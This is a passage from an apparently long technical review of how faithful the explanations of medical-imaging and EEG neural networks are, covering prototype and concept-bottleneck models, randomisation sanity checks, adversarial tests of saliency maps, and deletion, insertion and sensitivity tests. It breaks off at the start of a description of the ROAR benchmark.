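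One response is to compare the prototypes with expert annotations. *Prototype-based Interpretable Breast Cancer Prediction Models* (Pathak, 2024) did this for three prototype networks, using labels for the type of abnormality in public mammograms. This can reveal prototypes that mix several kinds of lesion, but it would miss a network that matches two lesions because of their compression, since both would have the right label. *The Co-12 Recipe for Evaluating Interpretable Part-Prototype Image Classifiers* (2023) notes that automatic comparisons of this kind have correlated poorly with how participants behave in user studies.

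### Prototypes for harmful EEG patterns

Barnett, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Improving Clinician Performance in Classification of EEG Patterns on the Ictal-Interictal-Injury Continuum*, applied prototypes to brain recordings from intensive care. Their network, ProtoPMed-EEG, sorts EEG samples into seizures, two kinds of periodic discharge, two kinds of rhythmic slow wave and "other". The study used 50,697 samples from 2,711 patients at Massachusetts General Hospital, labelled by 124 raters. Pairs of raters agreed on only 52% of samples on average, so the team used the majority vote as the correct answer.

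Each prototype is a whole 50-second recording, not a part of one. The network turns each recording into a list of 1,275 numbers and measures similarity by the angle θ between two lists:

s = 64 · cos θ

Identical directions score 64 and perpendicular ones score 0. There are 45 prototypes, five for each class and one for each of the 15 pairs of classes. The paired prototypes suit this task because some recordings fall between two classes, such as seizure and periodic discharges.

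The method needs no rectangle, which avoids the risk of misplacing one. But the clinician has to work out which property made the two recordings similar, such as the shape, spacing or amplitude of the discharges. Barnett and colleagues acknowledge this limitation, although they claim that the explanations have "perfect fidelity" to the network.

That claim holds for the complete sum but not necessarily for the part displayed on the screen. At the start of training, ten prototypes count towards each class (its own five and the five it shares) and the other 35 count against it. Training changes these weights, but the three prototypes that the full interface displays may still have less effect on the logit than the remaining 42.

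The team tested the system with eight medical workers, including a nurse, an EEG technician and several doctors, none of them EEG experts. Each classified the same 100 samples twice, two weeks apart, once with the system and once without. The team randomized the order, and three participants used the system in the first round and five in the second. Mean accuracy was 71% with the system and 47% without, and all eight participants did better with it.

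This is good evidence that the system helps non-experts with such samples, but it doesn't show that the prototypes were responsible. Participants saw both a prototype and a bar chart of the predicted classes, and they could have improved just by copying the chart. One participant found the probabilities useful, and another said the system was worst at finding comparable EEGs. A third condition with only the bar chart would have separated the two effects. Experts also largely agreed on these samples, so the benefit might be smaller for harder cases.

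### Typical and borderline sleep epochs

In *Building neural networks’ latent space to extract instance-based explanations for sleep staging*, Gagliardi, Alfeo and colleagues use real examples differently. They modified XSleepNet, which processes a sequence of scoring epochs. An extra term in the training error trains the network to produce similar final lists of numbers for epochs of the same stage, and very different lists for epochs of different stages.

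After training, a clustering method finds the epoch at the centre of each stage's cluster. A support vector machine, which draws a boundary between classes, finds epochs near the edges. A sleep expert can then check whether the central N2 epoch looks like typical N2 and whether the borderline epochs look ambiguous. In the published examples, the central N2 epoch had a K-complex and came from the middle of a stretch of N2, while a borderline epoch came from a transition to N3.

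Unlike ProtoPNet's prototypes, these examples play no part in the prediction, so they are a post-hoc explanation of a specially trained network. The team also left Wake out of the analysis to reduce noise, so the analysis doesn't cover the boundary between Wake and N1, where human scorers often disagree.

The study's most useful idea is its choice of baseline for the integrated gradients maps of these examples. It used the usual baseline of zeros for central epochs, but for a borderline epoch it used a neighbouring epoch from the other side of the boundary. The attributions for a borderline epoch therefore divide up the difference in score between two real recordings, rather than between sleep and a flat line. Even a convincing map would not show that a physician would reason the same way, and the study reports no test with physicians.

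### Predicting the findings first

A concept bottleneck model predicts findings that have names, then calculates the diagnosis from those findings alone. For an image x, a network g produces the scores c, and a simple function f turns them into the output:

c = g(x), S = f(c)

Suppose a model scores a chest X-ray from 0 to 1 for an enlarged heart, c₁, and fluid around the lungs, c₂. Its logit for heart failure is 3c₁ + 2c₂ − 3. If the scores are 0.9 and 0.2, the logit is 0.1 and the probability is 0.52. If a radiologist sees fluid and changes c₂ to 1, the logit rises to 1.7 and the probability to 0.85, without retraining. A radiologist can't correct the model through an ordinary attribution map, because editing the map doesn't change the prediction.

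IAIA-BL is a real example, since it predicts whether a mass is malignant only from its three margin scores. The published formula is

y = −16 · circumscribed − 10 · indistinct + 6 · spiculated

The logistic function then converts (y − 155) / 100 into a probability. The margin scores can fall outside the range 0 to 1, which makes corrections harder. The table uses made-up scores for a spiculated mass that the network has mistaken for a circumscribed one.

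| Scores | Circumscribed | Indistinct | Spiculated | Probability of cancer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| From the network | 9 | −17 | −15 | 10% |
| Only the spiculated score corrected | 9 | −17 | 9 | 32% |
| All three replaced with scores typical of a spiculated mass | −15 | −17 | 9 | 96% |

A mass that strongly resembles one type normally gets low scores for the others, so correcting one score is not enough. A usable system would let the radiologist choose "spiculated" and fill in all three scores. Even then, the correction might not change the patient's care, because doctors recommend a biopsy when the probability of cancer is above 2%.

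The weights are also easy to misread. The −10 seems to make an indistinct margin a sign of a benign mass. But each margin score starts out as the total similarity to prototypes of that type minus the total similarity to prototypes of the other two. If A, B and C are the totals for circumscribed, indistinct and spiculated prototypes, substituting them gives

y = −16(A − B − C) − 10(B − A − C) + 6(C − A − B) = −12A + 32C

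With these starting weights, similarity to the indistinct prototypes has no effect. Training then adjusts the weights, so this may not hold exactly in the trained network, but the example shows that even a sum of three terms takes care to interpret.

### When a concept carries more than its name

Researchers call it leakage when a concept score contains information about the label that the concept's name doesn't suggest. Suppose a network gives the concept "enlarged heart" a score c of 0.90 on ordinary films and 0.99 on films with a portable machine's marker. A radiologist would read both scores as "present". If the logit for heart failure is 40c − 38, the ordinary film gets a logit of −2 (probability 0.12) and the marked film gets 1.6 (probability 0.83). The marker changes the diagnosis, although the explanation lists the same finding for both patients.

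Leakage also makes corrections unreliable. If the radiologist enters 1 to confirm the network's finding that the heart in the ordinary film is enlarged, the probability still jumps from 0.12 to 0.88, which changes the diagnosis.

The risk is greatest when training adjusts both steps together and the list of findings is incomplete. The scores can then lower the training error by carrying diagnostic information that the list omits. *Saliency-driven explainable deep learning* warns of leakage when the concepts don't fit the disease, and notes that defining concepts accurately often requires extensive annotation.

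Rounding each score to 0 or 1 would prevent leakage in this example, but it would also discard real uncertainty. Another precaution, used in IAIA-BL, is to train the malignancy formula last with the rest of the network fixed, so that the malignancy labels can't shape the margin scores. This reduces the incentive for leakage but doesn't rule it out, because the scores are still unrounded and could reflect, say, the density of the surrounding breast tissue, which varies with age.

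### Adding up local scores

An additive model gives each region its own score and adds the scores to get the logit:

S = b + Σₖ s(xₖ)

Here xₖ is one region and b is a constant. BagNet, an image network by Brendel and Bethge, works this way, with regions that can be only 33 pixels wide. It averages the scores instead of adding them, which changes only the scale. The map consists of the terms of the sum, so there is no attribution method to choose.

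Take three patches of a retinal photograph that a network checks for diabetic retinopathy. A small bleed scores 2.5, a healthy vessel −0.4 and a bright fatty deposit 0.9. With b = −1, the logit is

2.5 − 0.4 + 0.9 − 1 = 2.0

A logit of 2 corresponds to a probability of 0.88. If a blank patch scores 0, covering the bleed lowers the logit by 2.5, to −0.5, and the probability to 0.38. The map predicts the effect of this edit exactly if the patches don't overlap. Because BagNet's patches overlap, a real edit changes several scores at once.

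An ordinary ResNet also averages over positions before a single final layer, so its logit is a sum of local scores too. But each score in a deep ResNet may depend on nearly the whole photograph, while each score in a BagNet depends on only one small patch. This restriction on the network is how BagNet avoids the problem with ProtoPNet's rectangles.

Additive multiple instance learning brings the idea to pathology slides. Ordinary attention MIL averages the patch embeddings and then applies the head. Additive MIL applies the head ψ to each weighted embedding separately and adds the results:

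S = Σₖ ψ(aₖ · hₖ)

If the head is linear and has no constant term, the additive model is the same as the attention model from the section on slides, whose logit was already the sum of each patch's weight times its score. The additive form matters when the head has several layers, because an ordinary model then mixes the patches inside the head and has no exact contribution for each patch.

Additive MIL's patch contributions add up exactly to the prediction, but they don't show how the prediction would change if a patch were removed, because removing one patch increases the attention weights of the others, as on the two-patch slide earlier. An additive model with fixed weights, like the retinal example, doesn't have this problem.

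### What a sum can't express

Additive models with fixed weights can't represent evidence that depends on a combination. Let S(A, B) be the logit when findings A and B are both present, S(A) and S(B) the logits with one of them, and S(0) the logit with neither. For any such model with A and B in separate regions,

S(A, B) − S(A) − S(B) + S(0) = 0

If neither finding alone changes the logit, the two together can't change it either. In retinal disease, a fatty deposit is more serious near the centre of vision, but a 33-pixel patch may not show how far away the centre is. On a breast slide, two abnormal duct spaces side by side give the same sum as two on opposite edges. A larger patch could include both, but would make the map coarser.

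How much this matters depends on the task. Retinal screening seems well suited to an additive design because a small bleed is evidence wherever it occurs. The design seems less suited to predicting a gene mutation from both the tumour and its surroundings.

As with slide heatmaps, a local score doesn't show which feature of the patch produced it, such as the bleed's colour or a speck of dust on the lens. Small patches make this easier to investigate because they contain fewer possible features, and an engineer can edit one patch and check its new score.

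### What these designs cost in accuracy

| Task | Readable design | Comparison network |
|---|---|---|
| Bird species, ProtoPNet on ResNet-152 | Accuracy 78.0% | 81.5% |
| Bird species, ProtoPNet on VGG-19 | Accuracy 78.0% | 75.1% |
| Margin of breast masses, IAIA-BL | AUC 0.951 | 0.947 |
| Malignancy of breast masses, IAIA-BL | AUC 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Harmful EEG patterns, ProtoPMed-EEG | AUC 0.91 | 0.89 |
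| Sleep stages, Gagliardi and colleagues | Accuracy 81.5% | 83.9% |

The bird results are the extremes among the six networks Chen and colleagues tested, so the loss of accuracy depends on the underlying convolutional layers. They recovered some accuracy by adding the logits of three ProtoPNets, which together reached 84.8%. The combined score is still a sum of similarities, but there are three times as many prototypes to read.

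The mammogram test set is too small to rule out a loss of performance from IAIA-BL's interpretable design. The 95% confidence interval for its malignancy AUC runs from 0.74 to 0.94, so the loss could be zero or substantial. The comparison for margins, if anything, favored VGG-16, because the team picked the VGG-16 version with the highest accuracy on the test images. Radiologists' estimates of malignancy reached an AUC of 0.91, though they had more information than the network.

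ProtoPMed-EEG's apparent gain may not come from its prototypes, because it received 50 seconds of signal, while the comparison network was built for 10. Its advantage is also less certain than the paper's tests suggest, because many samples came from the same patients. When the team resampled whole patients, ProtoPMed-EEG had the higher overall AUC in only 77% of the resamples. On 1,500 samples from another hospital, its AUC fell to 0.85.

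The sleep result is mixed too. Accuracy fell by 2.4 percentage points, but sensitivity rose from 78.6% to 81.5%.

The version of SomnoNet that averaged local predictions lost more accuracy, about eight percentage points, but it also did not use the neighbouring epochs. Comparing two versions that take the same input and differ only in the final step would be a fairer measure of the accuracy lost to averaging.

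## Tests that randomise the network or repeat its training

If an attribution map shows what a network has learned, erasing what it learned should change the map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) built two tests on this idea in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, and several medical studies have since repeated them.

### Replacing the weights

The first test needs a trained network and an image:

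1. Compute the attribution map.
2. Replace the weights of the layer nearest the output with random numbers and compute the map again.
3. Measure how similar the new map is to the original.
4. Randomise the next layer down as well, and continue until no trained weights remain.

In a variant of this test, Adebayo and colleagues randomised one layer at a time and left the others as trained. Their largest network was Inception v3, an image classifier trained on photographs, which they randomised in 17 blocks.

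After the last step, nothing the network learned is left. If the map still looks the same, it must come from the image and the network's architecture, so it can't show what the network learned.

Randomising the weights changed the maps from the plain gradient and Grad-CAM, but barely changed those from guided backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM, even when every weight was random. The maps that barely changed looked much like the output of an edge detector, a simple program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a network. The proof by Sixt and colleagues covers a related failure, in which the later layers stop affecting the map.

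Gradient times input and integrated gradients gave a mixed result. A bird in one photograph stayed visible in their maps after several blocks had become random, because both methods multiply by the input. Four made-up pixels show the effect on gradient times input:

| Pixel value | Trained gradient | Trained map | Random gradient | Random map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.5 | 5 | −0.6 | −6 |
| 8 | −0.4 | −3.2 | −0.5 | −4 |
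| 1 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0 | −0.2 | 0 |

If we ignore the signs, the two maps rank the pixels identically and their rank correlation is 1, but with the signs it is −0.2. Adebayo and colleagues also found that the signed correlation fell to zero almost as soon as they randomised the top layers, while the unsigned correlation stayed well above zero.

### Training on shuffled labels

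The second test trains a new network on the same images with their labels shuffled, so the network can only memorise which label goes with which image. Adebayo and colleagues trained the network until its accuracy exceeded 95% on the training images, although it did no better than guessing on new ones. They then compared its maps with those of a network trained on the true labels.

One test compares maps from a network trained on the true labels with maps from a second network trained on random labels. For CT scans, this would mean assigning the diagnoses at random. If the maps stayed the same, they couldn't be explaining a link between scan and diagnosis, because the second network had no such link to learn. On handwritten digits, the gradient maps changed and Grad-CAM's maps became patchier, but guided backpropagation still gave positive scores to most of the digit.

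### Eight methods on chest X-rays

Arun, Gaw and colleagues (2020) applied the weight test and three other criteria to radiology in *Assessing the (Un)Trustworthiness of Saliency Maps for Localizing Abnormalities in Medical Imaging*, which a radiology journal published in 2021. They used two public chest X-ray datasets, one of 10,675 images for pneumothorax (air around the lung) with the abnormalities outlined, and one of 14,863 images for pneumonia with boxes around the abnormalities.

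The eight methods included XRAI, which builds on integrated gradients but scores whole regions of the image. The criteria were:

- Localization: the map had to match the expert's outline better than the average of all outlines in the training and validation images, which ignores the patient's own X-ray.
- Sensitivity to weights: after full randomisation, the map had to resemble the original less than the maps of two different X-rays resemble each other.
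- Repeatability: maps from two separately trained copies of InceptionV3 had to have a similarity above 0.5.
- Reproducibility: the same threshold applied to maps from InceptionV3 and DenseNet121.

For the last three, the team measured similarity with the structural similarity index (SSIM), which is 1 for identical images and 0 for images with no structure in common. The table shows which datasets each method passed on.

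| Method | Localization | Sensitivity to weights | Repeatability | Reproducibility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| SmoothGrad | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Integrated gradients | Neither | Neither | Neither | Neither |
| Smoothed integrated gradients | Neither | Pneumonia | Neither | Neither |
| Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Pneumonia |
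| XRAI | Both | Neither | Both | Pneumonia |
| Guided backpropagation | Neither | Both | Pneumonia | Neither |
| Guided Grad-CAM | Neither | Both | Both | Pneumonia |

No method met all four criteria on either dataset. Networks trained specifically to find the abnormality located it better than the maps did in every comparison. For pneumothorax, the area under the precision-recall curve, which is 1 for a perfect match with the outlines, was 0.404 for the specialised network, 0.224 for XRAI and 0.142 for the average outline. For pneumonia, the figures were 0.596, 0.519 and 0.465.

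Maps from random networks provide a check on these localization scores. For pneumonia, guided backpropagation and integrated gradients matched the experts' boxes about equally well whether the network was trained or random. SmoothGrad matched them better when the network was random. The overlap these methods achieved on pneumonia therefore can't be credited to what the network had learned.

However, a low localization score doesn't prove that a map is unfaithful. Arun and colleagues mention a real example similar to the marker on the portable X-ray. Doctors insert a chest tube to treat a pneumothorax, so the tube can reveal the diagnosis, but it lies mostly outside the outline.

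The criteria can conflict. XRAI, for example, was the best method for localization and repeatability but failed the weight test on both datasets. Some of its repeatability may come from the image rather than the network, since a program that ignored the network and only traced edges would be perfectly repeatable.

Guided backpropagation passed the weight test here, although it was the main failure in 2018. The threshold may be one reason. Chest X-rays all show ribs and lungs in roughly the same places, so edge-like maps of two patients may already be quite similar, and a randomised map can then pass without changing much. The results also vary between body parts. Venkatesh, Mutasa and colleagues (2024), in *Gradient-Based Saliency Maps Are Not Trustworthy Visual Explanations*, applied four trustworthiness criteria to X-rays of the arm and shoulder. XRAI and integrated gradients passed the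 sensitivity test on these X-rays but had failed it on both chest datasets. Again, no method met all four criteria.

### Altering the X-ray instead of the network

Zhang, Chao and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Trustworthiness of Saliency Methods in Radiology AI*, object that tests like those of Arun and colleagues describe a method in general and can't assess the maps of one model. They made tiny changes to the X-ray instead of changing the network. In the sensitivity experiment, an algorithm searched for changes that would reverse the prediction but keep the map the same. In the robustness experiment, it searched for changes that would keep the prediction but move the map's bright area to a square in the top right corner.

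They summarise each experiment with the prediction-saliency correlation (PSC). If p and m are the prediction and map for an X-ray, and p′ and m′ are those for the altered version, then

PSC = corr( JS(p, p′), JS(m, m′) )

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is 0 for identical distributions and grows the more they differ. The correlation is across the test images. A PSC of 1 would mean larger changes in the prediction always came with proportionally larger changes in the map.

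The team tested seven methods on two networks trained to recognise five findings in CheXpert, a public collection of chest X-rays. The ranges cover all methods and both networks.

| | Sensitivity experiment | Robustness experiment |
|---|---|---|
| AUC before | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| AUC after | 0.01–0.05 | 0.88 |
| Similarity to the original map (SSIM) | 0.76–0.88 | 0.32–0.54 |
| Highest PSC reported in the abstract | 0.25 | 0.12 |

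The detailed results include slightly higher peaks of 0.26 and 0.13. In one example, the predicted probability of atelectasis (partial lung collapse) fell from 67.1% to 2%, but the maps barely changed. Zhang and colleagues report similar conclusions for a network that classifies tumours on brain MRI.

The low coefficients are not very surprising, because the algorithm deliberately held one quantity still while changing the other. They show that images exist where this is possible, but not how often a hospital would meet one. An unchanged map can also be correct. Suppose a logit is a weighted sum of the 50,176 pixels in a 224 × 224 image, and each weight is 0.1 or −0.1. Shifting every pixel by 0.001 in whichever direction reduces the logit lowers it by about 5, enough to take a probability from 0.92 to 0.08. The plain gradient doesn't change at all, and gradient times input changes by only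 0.0001 at each pixel, so its maps before and after the shift look identical even though each adds up to the logit of its own image.

The maps' lack of robustness is harder to excuse. If invisible changes to the image can move the map's bright area to the corner of the film without affecting the prediction, a clinician can't safely take that area as the reason for the prediction.

Zhang and colleagues also tested a commercial prototype without access to its weights. They used three networks of their own to alter X-rays, then ran the prototype on the altered images. Its AUC fell by 8.6%, while the similarity of its maps stayed above 0.88. This is a more realistic test, since the changes weren't tailored to the prototype. But the modest fall in AUC suggests that many predictions changed little, and the maps for those predictions should be stable.

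In the reader study, two physicians practised on 150 labelled pairs of X-rays, then tried to pick the altered image in each of 270 pairs. The one with 15 years of experience in chest imaging got 121 right (44.8%) and the one with two years got 63 (23.3%). Zhang and colleagues conclude that the changes are hard to spot. Guessing would average 135 correct, so the first result is compatible with guessing, but the second is far too low. Unless the less experienced physician left many pairs unanswered, they could probably see a difference but mistook the altered image for the original.

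### Glaucoma photographs

Sigut, Fumero and colleagues (2023) found much better results with the weight test in *In-Depth Evaluation of Saliency Maps for Interpreting Convolutional Neural Network Decisions*. They trained 20 networks, five for each of four architectures, to recognise glaucoma in photographs of the back of the eye. All nine attribution methods passed, with a rank correlation of at most about 0.25 between maps from the trained and random networks, even for guided backpropagation.

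Part of the explanation may be that Sigut and colleagues compared areas of the maps rather than individual pixels. They kept the pixels that scored at least 75% of the map's maximum and calculated the share in each of seven areas: the background and six sectors of the optic disc, where the optic nerve leaves the eye. A map could trace the same blood vessels before and after randomisation and still pass if its highest-scoring pixels moved to another sector.

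Results were less favourable in the label test, for which Sigut and colleagues changed the labels of half the training images and retrained the networks. For two architectures, the new maps from guided backpropagation and Score-CAM had median correlations near or above 0.5 with the original maps, and guided backpropagation reached 0.75 in some cases. The team dropped both methods. But if the new labels were drawn at random, about three-quarters of all labels would still have been correct, so some similarity between the maps would be reasonable.

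The study also compared maps between the trained networks. Maps from networks with the same architecture, trained on different subsets of the data, often correlated only weakly, with median correlations between 0 and 0.25 for two of the architectures. The average correlation between maps from different architectures was about 0.125. Many pairs of trained networks therefore produced maps that were no more similar than those from a trained network and a random one could be.

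Arun and colleagues treat disagreement between the maps of separately trained networks as a weakness of the attribution method, but Sigut and colleagues point out that the networks themselves may differ, since equally good networks can rely on different features. A low repeatability score can't distinguish between these causes. If one pneumothorax network seemed to rely on the edge of the collapsed lung and another on the chest tube, erasing the tube from the image and running both networks again would show whether they really differ.

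### Noise, signs and tasks

Whether a method passes also depends on how the tester compares the maps. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, show that SSIM rewards noise. For two maps A and B, one factor in its formula is

(2 · cov(A, B) + C) / (var(A) + var(B) + C)

where C is a small constant. If both maps are independent random noise, their covariance is zero and the factor is close to 0. A method that ignored the network and drew random dots would therefore get nearly the best possible score. Gradients in deep ReLU networks resemble noise, so the plain gradient may do well in the test partly for this reason. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) suggests a related cause, that randomising the weights makes the network's function less smooth and its gradients noisier.

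Other measures can give different results for the same maps. In *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025), maps from before and after randomisation were more similar by Pearson correlation than by rank correlation. The result can also depend on how signs are handled, as in the four-pixel example. Binder and colleagues cite a study in which integrated gradients failed the test until the testers kept the signs.

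*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (Yona and Greenfeld, 2021) argues that the choice of task distorts the test's result. A handwritten digit is the only object in its image, so a random network's map may highlight it, and so should a correct map of the trained network. Similar maps are then not evidence against the method. To avoid this problem, Yona and Greenfeld put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from one group, here the espresso. Both the plain gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted both objects for the untrained network, but only the espresso for the trained one.

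This shows that guided backpropagation can depend on what a network has learned, but not that it can explain a choice between classes, since its maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly the same. A network trained to ignore baboons may filter them out in its early layers, and any map computed by going back through those layers would then omit them.

Many medical images are more like the images of a single digit than the images of a pair. On a patch full of nuclei, both a trained and a random network might respond mostly to nuclei. A fairer test would use patches where the nuclei are irrelevant to the label.

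### What randomisation leaves in place

Randomising from the output down also necessarily preserves part of the original map. Binder and colleagues write the partly randomised network as g(φ(x)), where φ is the trained lower part and g is the randomised upper part. If φ doesn't depend on a pixel, neither does the output, whatever g is, so a faithful map must score that pixel zero both before and after g is randomised.

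Features with large activations also tend to keep making the largest contributions when later layers are randomised. Suppose φ ends in two units with activations of 10 and 1, and the next layer multiplies each by a random weight from the same bell curve centred on zero. The first unit still makes the larger contribution about 94% of the time. When Binder and colleagues randomised the upper layers of VGG-16, maps from layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) still highlighted faces and the outline of a fish, but not grass or water.

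In a ResNet, shortcut connections carry activations past each block of layers, so randomising one layer may change little. In a ResNet-34, the logits before and after randomisation were clearly correlated. If randomisation barely changes the network, a faithful map should stay nearly the same.

These arguments apply to partly randomised networks. They don't explain why guided backpropagation's maps changed little when Adebayo and colleagues randomised the whole network, and they are weaker against Arun and colleagues or Sigut and colleagues, whose verdicts rest on fully random networks. Müller, one of Binder's co-authors, helped invent LRP, which scores poorly on this test, but readers can check the argument themselves. Binder and colleagues also blurred parts of the image and measured the effect on the output, and found that guided backpropagation and several LRP variants clearly outperformed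 the gradient methods.

Passing a randomisation test is therefore at most a necessary condition for a good attribution method. A method can't explain a network if its maps don't depend on the weights for any task. But maps of random dots pass easily, and a good method can fail when the trained and random networks respond to the same object.

Medical papers sometimes conclude too much from passing a randomisation test. *LAYER*, a system that links lower back pain to particular layers of tissue, compared its scores before and after randomisation. The average size of the scores fell significantly, and the paper takes this as confirmation that they rely on learned weights. They may, but average size is a poor measure of this, because halving every weight in a network's final layer halves every gradient-based score without moving the brightest spots.

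## Tests that remove the highlighted input

Removal tests delete the parts of the input that an attribution map ranks highest and measure how much the trained network's output changes. Unlike randomisation tests, they change the input rather than the network. The engineer ran a single-step removal test when she erased the marker from the chest X-ray.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Petsiuk, Das and Saenko (2018), in *RISE*, popularised two scores, deletion and insertion. Deletion starts with the full image, replaces pixels from the highest-ranked down, and plots the probability of the predicted class after each step. If the map is faithful, the probability should fall quickly, so a smaller area under the curve is better. Insertion starts with an empty or blurred image and restores the pixels in the same order, so a larger area is better. Patch flipping on pathology slides resembles deletion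 but leaves patches out instead of replacing them.

Deletion and insertion detect different mistakes. Suppose an image has four regions, with lesions in A and B and nothing in C and D. One network gives cancer a probability of 0.9 if either lesion is visible, and another does so only if both are. Both networks give 0.1 otherwise. A correct map ranks the regions A, B, C, D, while a faulty map ranks the second lesion last, in the order A, C, D, B. The table gives the average of the five probabilities on each curve.

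| Network | Score | Correct map | Faulty map |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either lesion is enough | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.42 | 0.74 |
| Either lesion is enough | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| Both lesions are needed | Deletion (lower is better) | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Both lesions are needed | Insertion (higher is better) | 0.58 | 0.26 |

Deletion exposes the faulty map only if the lesions can stand in for each other, and insertion only if the network needs both.

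Both scores depend on the filling being neutral. Petsiuk and colleagues note that if the pixels restored to a plain canvas happen to form an oval, the network may recognise a balloon. They therefore started insertion from a blurred image, which has no sharp edges. For deletion they used a constant value, because a good classifier can often guess what a small blurred area contained.

*Making Sense of Dependence* (2022) recommends deletion over insertion because deletion starts from the real image, while insertion starts from an arbitrary image far from it. It also reports that insertion favours spread-out maps and deletion favours sharp ones, so a method's rank may depend on how blurry its maps are.

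Deletion and insertion scores can rank maps very differently on medical images. In *Comparison of attention models and post-hoc explanation methods for embryo stage identification*, Gomez, Fréour and Mouchère (2022) compared nine kinds of map on 100 microscope images of embryos. Five came from post-hoc methods applied to one ResNet-50, and four from networks with built-in attention. RISE, a method that averages random masks weighted by the network's score, had the best insertion score but the sixth-best deletion score. A prototype network came third in deletion and last in insertion. Overall, scores based on hiding regions favoured the attention networks, and scores based on revealing them favoured the post-hoc methods.

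This pattern may have little to do with the maps. The attention maps came from different networks, and if a network's predicted probability collapses whenever any input is missing, it will do well in deletion and badly in insertion regardless of its map. The comparison didn't include a random ranking for each network, which would have shown how much of the difference came from this sensitivity to missing input.

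### The sensitivity test

Deletion and insertion use only the order of a map's scores. Ancona and colleagues proposed a test that also uses their sizes. A map satisfies sensitivity-n if, for every set of n inputs, setting them to zero lowers the output by the sum of their attributions:

Σ Rᵢ (over the removed inputs) = S(x) − S(x with those inputs at zero)

When n is the total number of inputs, the equation is completeness with a zero baseline. No map can satisfy it for every n on the network relu(x₁ + x₂ − 1) at (1, 1), because removing either input lowers the output from 1 to 0, and so does removing both. Occlusion gives each input an attribution of 1, which is right for single removals, but the attributions sum to 2 when removing both inputs lowers the output by only 1. Integrated gradients give each input 0.5, which is right for the joint removal but too low for either single one. Ancona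 and colleagues prove that occlusion, gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP (with the ε-rule) and DeepLIFT (with the rescale rule) satisfy the equation for all n only if the network behaves linearly.

In practice, the tester removes about a hundred random sets of inputs and calculates the correlation between the predicted and actual changes in output. In Ancona and colleagues' experiments, occlusion of single inputs did best for very small sets and got steadily worse as the sets grew. They recommend integrated gradients, DeepLIFT or LRP for capturing the joint effect of many inputs.

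A high correlation doesn't mean that the predicted changes are the right size, because multiplying every score by ten doesn't change the correlation. Deleting random sets of pixels is also poorly suited to images with lesions. If a test deletes 5% of an image's pixels at random, about 95% of each lesion remains, and the network may still recognise it easily.

### Seven methods on EEG

In *Towards best practice of interpreting deep learning models*, Cui, Yuan and colleagues applied a modified sensitivity test and the deletion test to networks for brain-computer interfaces, using three public datasets.

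| Task | People | EEG channels | Length of recording | Recordings tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagined movement of the left hand, right hand, feet or tongue | 9 | 22 | 2 s | 900 |
| Response to correct or wrong feedback from a spelling device | 26 | 32 | 1.25 s | 1,000 |
| Alert or drowsy during simulated driving | 11 | 30 | 3 s | 1,100 |

The researchers trained two small convolutional networks, EEGNet and InterpretableCNN, on each dataset and tested them on people who weren't in the training data. For the sensitivity test, they set one continuous stretch of one channel to zero, covering 10% to 50% of the recording's length. This adds less artificial high-frequency noise than zeroing scattered samples. It also changes at most about 2% of the data, so the altered recording stays fairly close to the original.

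Four of the seven methods (gradient times input, integrated gradients, LRP and DeepLIFT) had median correlations between 0.4 and 1 and clearly beat maps of random numbers. In the deletion test, removing less than 10% of the data in the order given by these maps brought the probability of the predicted class below 0.2 in every setting. The other three methods (the plain gradient, deconvolution and guided backpropagation) had median correlations mostly around 0, and in most settings they did no better than random maps.

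Cui and colleagues use a linear model, S = Σᵢ wᵢ·xᵢ, to explain why four methods succeeded and the other three did not. Setting xᵢ to zero lowers the score by wᵢ·xᵢ, which is the value the four successful methods assign to xᵢ when the baseline is zero. The other three assign a value that depends only on wᵢ, so they can rank the inputs in the opposite order, as the gradients did in the earlier investment example.

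Setting inputs to zero favours methods that measure the effect of that change, which limits what the result means. The plain gradient would be exactly right for the linear model if the test instead raised each voltage slightly. Its failure here is still a good reason not to use it to find the parts of a recording that produced a score.

Random maps are also a weak control for methods that multiply by the input, because those methods' scores partly follow the voltage. Multiplying the voltages by shuffled gradients would have been a stricter comparison.

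Individual maps varied a great deal, even with the four better methods. For imagined movement, when the stretches were half the recording's length, correlations mostly ranged from 0.6 to 1 for EEGNet and from 0.2 to 0.8 for InterpretableCNN. For drowsiness, they stayed between 0.8 and 1 for both networks.

In one recording that InterpretableCNN misclassified, the map gave the highest score to channel CP3, an electrode over the left side of the head. Removing that channel should have lowered the predicted class's probability, but the probability rose from 0.60 to 0.98. The map's correlations were also poor, between 0.09 and 0.59. EEGNet's map of the same recording looked similar, but its correlations were between 0.74 and 0.89, and deleting the highlighted 7% of the data lowered the probability from 0.5 to 0.

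The rise to 0.98 refutes the claim that CP3 supported the prediction, at least compared with a flat channel. It doesn't show that the network ignores CP3, since the probability would have stayed at 0.60 if CP3 had no effect. The flat line may itself have pushed the prediction up.

Cui and colleagues recommend printing the test results below every map, so that readers can reject maps like this one. The results also need a control that deletes the same amount of data elsewhere in the recording. In one drowsy recording, deleting the highlighted alpha bursts lowered the probability from 1.0 to 0.28, but the deletion covered 28% of the data, and deleting a different 28% might also have lowered it considerably.

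A map can pass a removal test and still highlight something other than brain activity. In a driving recording, the network used eye blinks to detect alertness, and removing them reversed its prediction, so the map was faithful. Whether the blinks are useful evidence or an artefact depends on the system's purpose.

### Retraining after removal

*A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (Hooker, Erhan and colleagues, 2018) shows how much replacing pixels can lower a network's accuracy. A ResNet-50 trained on photographs was 76.68% accurate. When a random 90% of the pixels in each test image were replaced with the average colour, its accuracy fell to 0.5%. A new network trained on images altered in the same way reached 63.53%. The altered images therefore still contained plenty of information about the label, but the original network couldn't use it because it had never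 seen such images.

Their test, ROAR (remove and retrain), takes this into account:

1. Compute a map for every training and test image.
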